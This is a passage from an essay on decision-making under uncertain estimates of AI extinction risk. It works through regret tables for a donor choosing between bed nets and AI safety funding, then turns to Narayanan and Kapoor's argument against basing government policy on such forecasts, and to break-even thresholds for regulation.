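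Karnofsky says that priors are debatable and that he trusts his intuitions more than his mathematical framework. His main evidence is that people have often calculated that some action would have enormous value, and few of those actions turned out that way. Kaas answers that if each had only a 10 percent chance of success, a handful of failures is weak evidence against the calculations. That is fair, but the donor can at least count such cases. Even without an exact prior, she has good reason not to rank a guessed thousandfold benefit above a measured tenfold one just because the number is larger.

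(The argument is also narrower than some readers assumed. Nick Beckstead pointed out that Karnofsky hadn't claimed that it defeats charities working on existential risk in general.)

### Choosing without agreeing on a number

A donor can also leave the estimate as it is and look for a choice that does acceptably well across the whole disputed range, which is called robust decision making. One way is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the one she would have made if she had known the truth.

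The table shows the regret, in expected lives, from spending the whole $1 billion on nets or on AI safety. The figures use the earlier assumptions that nets save 200,000 people and that the AI programme cuts the risk by a thousandth.

| True risk of extinction from AI | Regret if she chose nets | Regret if she chose AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0 | 169,000 |
| 3% | 46,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,440,000 | 0 |

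If she wants to minimize her largest possible regret, she should choose AI safety, where it is 169,000 lives, compared with 1,440,000 for nets. But this rule gives a lot of power to whoever supplies the highest estimate. Adding a forecaster who said 99 percent would raise the largest regret from choosing nets to nearly eight million lives, even though she would have learned nothing about AI.

The table also leaves out the weakest input, which is how much the AI programme cuts the risk. If it cuts the risk by only a ten-thousandth, nets do better in all three rows, and at 0.38 percent the programme saves about 3,100 people. A donor who insists on saving at least 100,000 people in every case should therefore choose nets. Both rules are cautious, but they lead to opposite choices because one is meant to avoid missing a great opportunity and the other to avoid achieving almost nothing.

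Splitting the money is a compromise for a donor who doesn't trust any of the probabilities enough to commit all the money based on it. If half the money buys half the benefit, $500 million for nets saves 100,000 people whatever happens with AI, and the other $500 million halves the largest regret from choosing nets alone, to 720,000 lives. However, the split isn't the best choice for any one probability.

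She could also pay to find out more. Suppose she accepts a risk of 3 percent and thinks the programme is equally likely to cut it by a thousandth or by a ten-thousandth. On average it would save about 135,000 people, so she would buy nets. If she could learn the truth first, she would fund the programme half the time, saving 246,000 people, and buy nets the other half, for an average of 223,000 saved. That answer would be worth about $100 million, a tenth of her budget. A real study would be worth less because it couldn't give her certainty, but she could start with a small grant and see what it achieves.

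### When a government acts on the number

A donor can use a guess to decide how to spend her own money. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They object to governments using the forecasts to restrict what people do.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think no data, theory or track record supports the figures for extinction from AI, and a citizen can't examine a forecaster's hunch. So a reasonable person can reject the probability and any restriction that depends on it.

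They add that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions, so they examine only why the estimates might be too high. They would ask for less proof when the stakes are lower, for example when a government prepares for job losses.

Break-even analysis shows why some people worry about basing policy on rough estimates. Suppose that halting AI development for some years would cost Americans $1 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. If the government values each American life at $10 million, the halt is worth it at any risk above 0.06 percent. A government that reasoned only in this way could impose a drastic policy even though nobody can tell whether the risk is that high or much lower.

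That calculation leaves out what people would gain if AI turned out well. In an earlier thought experiment, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who aren't very averse to risk would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2 percent or less. If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25 percent. People who agreed that the risk was 20 percent could therefore still disagree about halting AI, because they differ in how much risk they would accept for its benefits.

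The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that not knowing whether the risk is 10 percent or negligible also undermines confidence in doing nothing. A government that leaves companies alone exposes its citizens to whatever risk there is, and most of them never agreed to that. Forcing people to do something may need a stronger justification than failing to protect them. But that doesn't show that the risk is low, and someone who thinks so still has to give reasons.

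Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that governments should also choose policies that help if the risk is high. Suppose a cheap testing rule pays for itself by preventing ordinary cyberattacks and also cuts the risk of extinction by a thousandth. It passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the risk is 20 percent, the rule only lowers it to 19.98 percent, and a government that stopped there would have done far too little.

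Shulman and Thornley share the concern about what citizens can accept, but think governments can meet it. They reject policies based on the value of all future generations, because many people don't hold that view and such policies could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They propose that governments spend what present-day citizens would be willing to pay for their own safety, as governments already do in cost-benefit analysis.

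This removes a controversial value but keeps the controversial probability. A government can make the probability easier to defend by publishing the lowest risk at which its policy would be worthwhile. For a testing rule that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a thousandth, that threshold is about 0.03 percent. Officials would then have to show that the risk is at least that high and that the tests would reduce it by that much, but they wouldn't have to defend an estimate of 20 percent. A citizen who objected to the rule would know which claims to dispute.
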